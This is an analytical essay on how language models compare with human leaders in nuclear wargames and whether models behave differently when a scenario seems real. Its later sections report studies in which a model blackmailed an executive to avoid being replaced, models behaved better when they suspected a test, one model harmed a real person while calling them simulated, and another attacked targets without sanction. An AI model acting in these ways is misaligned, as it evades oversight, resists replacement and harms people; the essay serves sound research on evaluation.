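Richard Nixon watched a demonstration of the war plan aboard the presidential command aircraft in May 1969. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon "obviously worries about the lightly tossed-about millions of deaths", as the journalist Garrett Graff reports in the Star Tribune. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded, "If that's all there is, he won't do it." These remarks suggest that Nixon recoiled from the size of the attack, so a smaller option might have tempted him more.

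Nixon never used nuclear weapons, even though the war in Vietnam was going badly. But in October 1969, five months after the demonstration, he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to make the Soviet Union press North Vietnam for a settlement. Someone who had watched him on the aircraft might have correctly predicted that he would not launch, but failed to foresee the alert.

Graff also spoke to Barry Walrath, a pilot of the command aircraft, who had watched many drills in which an official played the president. Walrath recalled that these stand-ins always waited at least until missiles had hit the United States, and often ordered no strike at all, although they knew it was a drill. This is one man's memory, but it points the same way as DETEX. (Graff adds that presidents by tradition never played themselves, which the Carter documents contradict.)

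A 1983 game called Proud Prophet went very differently. Its lead players included the actual secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, John Vessey. In Paul Bracken's account, which the National Security Archive summarizes, they followed the standard crisis policies and ended up in a major nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. The players may have been testing official policy, while Walrath's stand-ins seem to have followed their own consciences. A player's goal can evidently matter as much as whether the stakes are real.

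Bracken argues that the game's disastrous outcome made the Reagan administration more moderate. Much of the report on the game is still secret, so his claim is hard to check. If he is right, Proud Prophet itself caused some of the officials' later restraint, and comparing that restraint with the game would exaggerate how much real stakes restrain people.

### Retaliation and first use

Most of the presidential exercises rehearsed retaliation, which is a different decision from using nuclear weapons first. In Carter's exercise, Soviet missiles were already in flight, and American policy depended on a promise to strike back. A leader who uses nuclear weapons first turns a crisis or a conventional war into a nuclear war, and could usually avoid that by accepting a loss. Someone could consider retaliation a duty and still find first use unthinkable.

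A person could also be more willing to use nuclear weapons first than to retaliate, so willingness to retaliate is not a reliable upper limit on willingness to use them first. A strike on Soviet cities after an attack would not bring back the dead, and James Callaghan, a former British prime minister, said he had "terrible doubts" about whether he would have ordered one. A leader who refused to retaliate with a thousand warheads might still fire one small weapon to stop an invading army.

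The same caution applies to an American exercise in February 2020. According to the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the United States answered a Russian nuclear attack in that exercise with tactical nuclear weapons. The exercise would be a fair comparison for a model that retaliates, but not for one that launches first because it is losing a conventional war.

### Eight decades without nuclear use

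Payne is one of several people who treat the absence of nuclear use since 1945 as the standard for models. *Politically Unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenario writers should include the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises. A game that opens with an invasion and a nuclear mobilization skips the stage at which governments have usually found a way out. For such a game, the historical rate for crises in general is the wrong value of Hr, the real leaders' level.

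Few real crises have come close to such a situation, and a short record of zeros is weak evidence that the true rate is low. Suppose each severe crisis has the same probability p of nuclear use, and that crises are independent. The chance of seeing no nuclear use in n crises is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest rate compatible with the record is the value of p that solves

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

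Unless n is very small, the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Severe crises, none with nuclear use | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The upper limit on the rate of nuclear use depends mostly on which crises count. Including hundreds of minor confrontations would lower the limit to about 1 percent, but would mainly show that leaders don't use nuclear weapons in such confrontations. If only ten crises were severe enough to be comparable, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent, though it may well be far lower.

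The historical record excludes very high rates of nuclear use. If leaders had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of severe crises, as Payne's models did in their games, the chance of getting through ten crises without nuclear use would be about one in ten trillion. But the record can't show whether leaders behave differently from fairly restrained players. In the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten crises without nuclear use would be 39 percent, or 15 percent if both sides in each crisis had nuclear weapons and the same chance of using them.

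Even this calculation overstates how much the historical record can tell us. Crises are not independent, because leaders learn from earlier ones and the same person may face several. The real crises were also not much like the game's second scenario. One of the closest is probably the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, but it was far smaller than the invasion in the game.

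A similar calculation shows how much Payne's worry about survivorship bias matters. Suppose a share s of nuclear uses would have grown into wars that left nobody to do the counting. Among the outcomes that leave someone to count, the chance that a crisis passed without nuclear use is

**(1 − p) / (1 − s·p)**

If every nuclear use were fatal to the observers (s = 1), the probability that surviving observers would see a clean record would equal 1 for any p below 1, and the record would contain no information about p. If half were fatal, the upper limit from ten crises would rise from 26 to 41 percent. If a tenth were fatal, as might be true of battlefield strikes, it would rise only to 28 percent. Not everyone accepts this correction for our own survival.

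Luck also complicates the record, because a near miss and a crisis that was never dangerous both count as zero in the calculation. Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis credited Kennedy's brilliant management. According to Morgan (2023) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians now describe a dangerous draw that also owed something to last-minute compromise and good luck. A mathematical model of the crisis by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink.

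A leader who is very unlikely to order a nuclear strike can still take large risks of nuclear war, because part of the danger in a crisis comes from accidents and misunderstandings. Khrushchev said that he lost several nights' sleep after his first nuclear briefing, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", but he later put missiles in Cuba.

H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023) discusses work by Pauly and McDermott, who argue that chance in nuclear crises does not remove leaders' freedom to choose. To judge a model's decisions, we need to know how often leaders would choose to use nuclear weapons, and we would learn little about that from a near miss caused by an accident.

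Experienced people mostly held back in both the official games and the historical crises. The simplest explanation is that their true rates of nuclear use are low in both settings and that real stakes change them little, but the evidence is too limited to rule out a larger effect. If no team used nuclear weapons in any of Pauly's 26 games, and ten real crises were comparable, the upper limits on the true rates would be about 11 percent for the games and 26 percent for the crises. The same evidence would then be consistent with real stakes lowering the rate by up to 11 percentage points or raising it by up to 26.

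## Language-model wargame results and what they were compared with

Human wargame play and crisis history are both uncertain standards for judging a model. Researchers who run language models through simulated crises have used one, the other, or neither, so words such as "aggressive" and "high" mean different things in different studies.

### Payne's tournament

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

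On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven forms of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The lowest nuclear step was to announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the highest was to attack the enemy's capital and cities.

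The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright, and otherwise the side ahead at the time limit won. Civilian deaths did not affect who won.

Some of the scenarios strongly encouraged the use of nuclear weapons. In one, the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy wanted to overthrow the government and "all options must be considered". The biography of one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. When a model escalated, it was therefore partly following the role it had been given.

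### Counting nuclear use

At least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against a copy of itself.

| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%), by choice |
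| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%), both by accident |

Counted by side instead of by game, the models crossed the threshold in 32 of 42 appearances, or about three quarters.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of six without. In one game it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, and the two scenarios quoted above both had deadlines. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

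The count of "tactical use" includes some moves that were only threats. Payne gave each rung a number and counted every move at or above 450, a single tactical strike. Two of the higher rungs, 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities. He reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these cases occurred in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be 81 percent instead of 95.

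The count also includes accidents. When a model chose a nuclear step, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a step one to three rungs higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and that they happened 46 times in the 21 games.

Accidents mattered most at the top of the escalation ladder. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once, and that was Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, and accidents in the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. Payne explains this clearly, though some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. Accidents probably caused few of the crossings into tactical nuclear use, because a model had to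 be near that threshold already, but the published totals don't count accidental crossings separately.

Press accounts and commentary blurred several of these distinctions. At least one side engaged in nuclear signaling, meaning alerts and threats, in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent, but Panda and Reddie give 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side did. According to the LessWrong critique, moves at or above the tactical threshold made up at most 11 percent of any model's actions, but Common Dreams' headline said that AI chose nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions. Nuclear escalation was avoidable, although Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* described it as "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario. When GPT-5.2 played its copy in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted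 all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

### High compared with what

Payne calls these rates high compared with leaders' behavior in real crises, a record that he admits may reflect survivorship bias. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, makes the same comparison.

The nearest human result from a game comes from SIGNAL, where players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of games. The models did so in 95 percent of Payne's games, but the greater length of those games could explain the difference. They averaged about 16 turns, which gave the two sides about 31 decisions per game, compared with at most ten in SIGNAL. At SIGNAL's rate of about 12 percent per opportunity, people would use nuclear weapons in 98 percent of games with 31 opportunities.

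This calculation understates how aggressive the models were relative to people, because many of Payne's games ended soon after someone used a nuclear weapon, so the models had fewer than 31 opportunities before the first use. Even with only 20 opportunities, though, the human figure would be 93 percent. The 95 percent figure is therefore no evidence that the models were more aggressive than SIGNAL's players, although the two games differ in too many other ways to show that people and models are equally aggressive.

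No model picked any of the eight concessions in about 650 choices, which is harder to dismiss. The mildest option they used, returning to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. The models did sometimes reduce the violence, and they de-escalated about a quarter of the time after an opponent's nuclear-level move.

The rules explain some of this, because a model lost territory on the turn it made a concession, and territory decided the winner. Still, people sometimes make concessions in games, as the Red team tried to do in RAND's third European crisis game. If people played Payne's game and often made concessions, that would be better evidence that models and people differ than the rate of nuclear use is.

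Panda and Reddie don't find the escalation surprising, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They also learn from governments' exaggerated public threats, but not from the doubts that officials express in private. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a model could have learned to imitate how people talk about nuclear war, which may be more warlike than how they act in a game or a crisis.

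### Experts and models in the same game

Measuring the game gap requires people and models to play the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play the same wargame as three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o).

The players acted as senior American officials in a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, Chinese militia boats were harassing an American carrier group, and the players recommended when the group could fire and whether it should use a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had killed Chinese fishermen, and the players planned a response to China's reaction. The two moves offered 21 actions in total, none of them nuclear, and teams could choose as many as they liked.

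GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action, so some matches may be real differences that the study was too small to detect.

The number of matches is also a poor measure of how aggressive a model is. GPT-3.5 had the most matches but was the most confrontational of the three models, choosing to fire at nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

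The differences from the experts did not all point the same way:

| Move | What models chose more often than experts |
|---|---|
| First | All three: hold fire unless fired upon |
| First | GPT-4 and GPT-4o: let the AI weapon pick targets, with a human deciding whether to fire |
| Second | All three: increase defense production |
| Second | GPT-3.5: call up reserves or start a draft |
| Second | GPT-4: gather domestic intelligence |
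| Second | GPT-4o: clandestine or special operations |

The models were therefore more reluctant than the experts to shoot first, but two of them were more willing to use an untried weapon. Lamparth and colleagues see no clear pattern in the second move. Payne cites the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than the human players. This is a stronger claim than the one in the study's own summary, that model responses "can be more aggressive".

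Lamparth and colleagues also calculated an overall aggressiveness score, which is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, adjusted for the total. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Gathering intelligence, defending and trying to preserve the status quo count as aggressive, with the same weight as an invasion.

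Even this score depended on how the researchers prompted the models. They usually had the model write out a discussion among six imaginary officials before it chose. Longer discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. A model's game gap can therefore change with how much it writes before deciding.

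More basically, these results may not reflect the models' own preferences, because the instructions told each model to simulate a team of people and to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. A model that chose more aggressive actions than the experts may have been aggressive itself or may have wrongly predicted what experts do. The models weren't very flexible imitators, since describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their choices. Advising a government is a different task, and this study doesn't show what a model would recommend.

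The study's human baseline is unusually good for this field because the players had relevant experience and received the same scenario as the models. But their briefing called the crisis "purely hypothetical", so the study measures how well the models match experts in a wargame, rather than in a real crisis.

### Escalation scores without people

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, with no human players. Each day, every nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: without initial conflict, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. They told the models in the prompts that the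 nations' actions would have real-world consequences.

The researchers scored each action for how escalatory it was. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a version of the scale in which a peaceful action such as disarmament scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. One nuclear attack therefore outweighs 29 peaceful actions. This weighting is defensible as a moral judgment, but an average score can depend heavily on a few rare events.

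All five models escalated, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Axios later summarized the finding as AI being "eager to escalate", but the study doesn't show how eager people would have been. A simulation that begins at peace has much more room to escalate than to calm down, so people in the same position might well have escalated too.

Rivera and colleagues come closest to a human comparison when they cite Emery's history of the RAND games for the claim that computer models escalated more than human players. But people made the moves in both of the 1950s games that Emery contrasted. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the details of their prompts probably affected how the language models behaved.

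The study does support comparisons between models. GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and unpredictable, and in a policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the researchers stress that it was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A single untrained model is thin evidence about the effect of training, but Payne likewise suspects that such training is behind GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. (Panda and Reddie credit him with the view that it makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse.)

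Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment to see whether users could reduce the escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, in the situation with no initial conflict. In some versions they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In others they added up to 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
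|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared entirely. They had been rare to begin with, at about six in ten simulations.

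The effect of temperature is the more interesting result, because nobody told the model to be peaceful. It suggests that some of the escalation was random, with the model occasionally picking an unlikely and drastic action, much as a bored wargame player might launch at random. If so, a model's escalation score depends partly on a setting the user can change.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their experiment doesn't establish this. It shows that one model can become less escalatory, but a 57 percent reduction could leave it above or below the human level. They also note that the simulation doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the less escalatory model might have conceded things that a government would want to keep.

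Other studies compare models only with one another or with themselves. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares each of nine models with itself by presenting the same crisis in different languages. (Several of the models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine take part when the strike is a move in a game.) Researchers can use this design to test whether language affects how much a model escalates, but not whether it escalates too much in any of the languages.

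### Students and newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) again compared language models with human players, this time using newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The human players were graduate students at American universities, and the comparison used four simulations written for teaching. Three were about tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

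In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students from 25 percent (Grok) to 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about the same as chance. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would produce agreement of roughly 17 to 33 percent.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the models apparently had to plan their second move without knowing what anyone else had done in the first round. The published prompt requires choices for every country in both rounds at once, whereas the students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again.

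The human sample was also small, with 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second, apparently one group's answer to each question. A second group of students might have agreed with the first only half the time, in which case Gemini's 54 percent agreement would be about the same as a human group's.

The students and all six models moved to more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices were in the middle of the range, and Mistral's severity rose most consistently. The researchers tested whether each model escalated between rounds but report no test of whether any model chose more severe actions than the students. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, which is weak evidence of how they acted, since GPT-5.2 also described its nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament as "controlled".

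Still, recent models from the same companies looked reckless in Payne's contest for territory and fairly ordinary in a classroom exercise, so the choice of game can matter as much as the choice of yardstick.

### The yardstick behind each verdict

| Study | What the models were compared with | Verdict it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leaders since 1945, and one another | The models used nuclear weapons far more often in this game than leaders have in real crises |
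| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts playing the same game with hypothetical stakes | Three older models differed from experts on 5 to 12 of 21 actions, in both directions |
| Rivera and colleagues | The researchers' own scale, and one another | Five older models escalated, and the one without human-feedback training escalated most |
| Elbaum and Panter | The same model with its original settings and prompt | Simple changes made one small model less escalatory |
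| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | The same model in another language | Whether language changes a model's choice |
| Solopova and colleagues | Graduate students in the same simulations with hypothetical stakes | Some newer models often chose as students did in the first round, with no demonstrated excess in severity |

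## Whether models act differently when a scenario seems real

Language models in wargames face hypothetical stakes too, and many can tell that the stakes are hypothetical, so they might advise a government differently in a real crisis. Nobody has measured this stakes shift, Mr − Mg, for a nuclear crisis. In other settings, some models behave worse when a scenario seems real, some behave better, and some don't change.

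### What a model can have at stake

Unlike people, a language model can't be paid by an experimenter or killed in a war, so real stakes for a model have to be the consequences for others, such as the people who would die if a general followed its advice. Those deaths can affect the advice only through what the model treats as true about them, which depends on its training and the text it is given. Researchers can vary that text and see whether the model's choices change.

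In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated consequences changed how models gambled. Nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of more or fewer. In some versions the tokens meant nothing. In others, the prompt stated that each token would bring a person $10, or that more tokens would give an AI more computing power or change how it answered in future. Eight of the nine models reacted to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically significant changes were toward the safer choice. Most of the changes were small. For example, to avoid a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted about 0.7 fewer tokens when a person's money was at stake than when the tokens meant nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated any of these outcomes as real.

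They also varied the size of imaginary dollar prizes. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when that value was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. Three other leading models also became more cautious as the prizes grew. People in Holt and Laury's experiments did so only when the larger prizes were real, so these models reacted to imaginary money somewhat as people react to real money. The models may have learned this pattern from text about human choices. We shouldn't assume that models discount hypothetical stakes just because people do.

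Telling a model that the stakes are real doesn't mean it will accept the claim. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told several models that they were deployed, meaning in ordinary use, and then asked whether they were in a test. Depending on the model and the style of the prompt, they still answered that it was a test 15 to 55 percent of the time. (They were right.)

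A claim can also change behavior without being believed. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned models about plans from a simulated crime spree, and in some conditions told them that a user was carrying out such plans in the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated this claim as credible, but its refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 percent when the prompt included both the claim and a statement about responsibility. It may have refused as a precaution, since even a small chance that people are in danger is a reason to stop. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the strongest version of the claim in 94.5 percent of runs but never refused.

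### A nuclear choice framed as a game

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advise a country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are scripted and end with Alpha arming its weapons, so the model makes only the final choice. A launch eliminates Beta, which can't retaliate, and wins the game at once. The prompt describes "an academic game theory simulation" in which Alpha's leaders expect to win, and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

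In one scenario Alpha is losing, with 10 percent of the oranium to Beta's 55 percent. In another they are tied at 30 percent each, and in the third Alpha is winning by 55 percent to 10 and doesn't need to launch. Each model played each scenario 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a launch.

| Model | Losing, English | Tied, English | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
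|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

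The models that refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, notably Claude Sonnet, all took part in this game. Labelling the scenario a game may remove a restraint that they would show in a real crisis, but their participation alone doesn't establish this.

The study doesn't establish that. It doesn't report how many refusals there were, and every run in the table used the game framing, so there is no launch rate without that framing. The direct question was as hypothetical as the game but blunter, and a model might refuse it because it resembles requests that training discourages, rather than because it seems real. A refusal also isn't a recommendation to hold fire, since a leader who gets no answer still has to decide. In a real crisis, officials might instead ask the model to compare options for a memo.

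The framing effect shows that the wording of a request can determine whether some models give any advice at all. Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of tied contests in the game, but a researcher who tested only the direct question might have called it safe. Calling the scenario a game doesn't make every model aggressive, though. Opus never launched in English unless Alpha was losing, even though the rules rewarded launching and nobody could be hurt.

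The effect of language is better established, because the study varied it directly. In a further test of the winning scenario, Claude Sonnet was given the same English prompt and told to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without either instruction, it launched in 40 percent of runs, so the instruction to reason in English also had a large effect. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often brought up civilian deaths, which were not mentioned in the prompt. Even in English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary in its reasoning, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Sonnet may have been justifying a choice it was already going to make, but these results suggest that a model's restraint can depend on whether the victims come up in its reasoning at all,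 as well as on whether it thinks they are real.

Naming the type of exercise can also change a model's choices. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the model gpt-oss-120B a classic psychology problem in which people choose differently depending on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option 99 percent of the time for gains and 38 percent for losses. When it didn't, the model nearly always took the sure option, so the framing barely affected its choices. One explanation is that the model reproduced the result it had learned such experiments produce. A prompt that announces a game theory simulation could similarly elicit the ruthless reasoning found in game theory textbooks.

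### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness includes detecting that a scenario isn't real and detecting that someone is testing how the model behaves. A model may do either without the other. Most measurements concern whether it detects the test.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI used tools to carry out tasks. Its update of the study tested 12 models on newer material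 and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Another method is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent, while the share in which it spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

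The most recent results also vary a lot between models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through simulated computer-security exercises. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent and the other models in less than 10 percent. In only 2 percent of runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. When asked, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often.

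How often models show awareness of being tested also depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how models respond to hints about a preferred answer, and 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5 percent of runs under every condition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's tournament, showed far more awareness of being tested in traditional tests than in real user traffic.

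Researchers have tried to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its internal activity, with limited success. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six models they studied, but it barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test. None of the detection methods they checked against this symbol worked reliably.

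Many wargame prompts describe the scenario as a game, so the model doesn't need to detect that it is unreal. It is less clear how often the model also suspects that someone is judging its willingness to launch.

### Blackmail in runs that seemed real

The best-known evidence that models act differently when a scenario seems real comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

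| What the model stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

If the stated belief caused the difference, tests greatly understate how badly this model would behave in reality. But the model, not Anthropic, determined which runs counted as "real" and which as "evaluation", so the two groups could differ in other ways. For instance, a model that reasoned more carefully in some runs might be more likely in those runs both to notice that the story was contrived and to see that blackmail was wrong. The model might also have described the situation in whatever way suited what it was about to do. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

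The notice itself is closer to an experimental treatment, because Anthropic added it. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96 percent when it also had a conflicting goal. With the notice, the rate was at most about 30 percent, even counting every undecided run as blackmail. So prompting the model to consider whether it was in a test apparently made it blackmail much less often. But the notice also made the model stop and deliberate, which might have helped even without any mention of a test.

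A later case shows that a model's stated belief about whether a scenario is real can be misleading. During a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person outside the test while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real. The model increasingly acknowledged, when asked, that continuing would harm someone real, but it continued in every run they observed. Many of its reasons for thinking the person was simulated were invalid, and all the invalid ones favored continuing. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The model's plan seems to have influenced its stated belief at least as much as the reverse.

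*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra often described the same targets as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and frequently acted against them while unsure which they were.

### Experiments that change the belief

To learn whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change that belief themselves. One way is to edit the model's reasoning partway through, adding or deleting a remark about being tested, and let it continue. Donnelly and colleagues summarize two studies that did this. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the edits changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

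Another method is steering, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model is answering. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) showed that steering changes behavior on safety-related tasks, though the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model, reports that suppressing such patterns made the model more willing to help with harmful requests but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The increased willingness to help may be the more relevant result for a model advising military leaders, since a leader who wants to strike may be asking the model to agree.

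These experiments are better evidence of causation than Anthropic's comparison. But an internal pattern associated with tests may also be associated with formal language, danger or suspicion of the user, and steering would then change all of them together. None of the experiments involved a military crisis.

### Aggressive fiction or good behavior under test

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the two kinds of awareness bias a test in opposite directions. A model that knows its targets are imaginary may do things it would not do to real people, which makes the test overstate the danger. The test understates the danger when a model suspects its conduct is being tested, because it may then behave unusually well.

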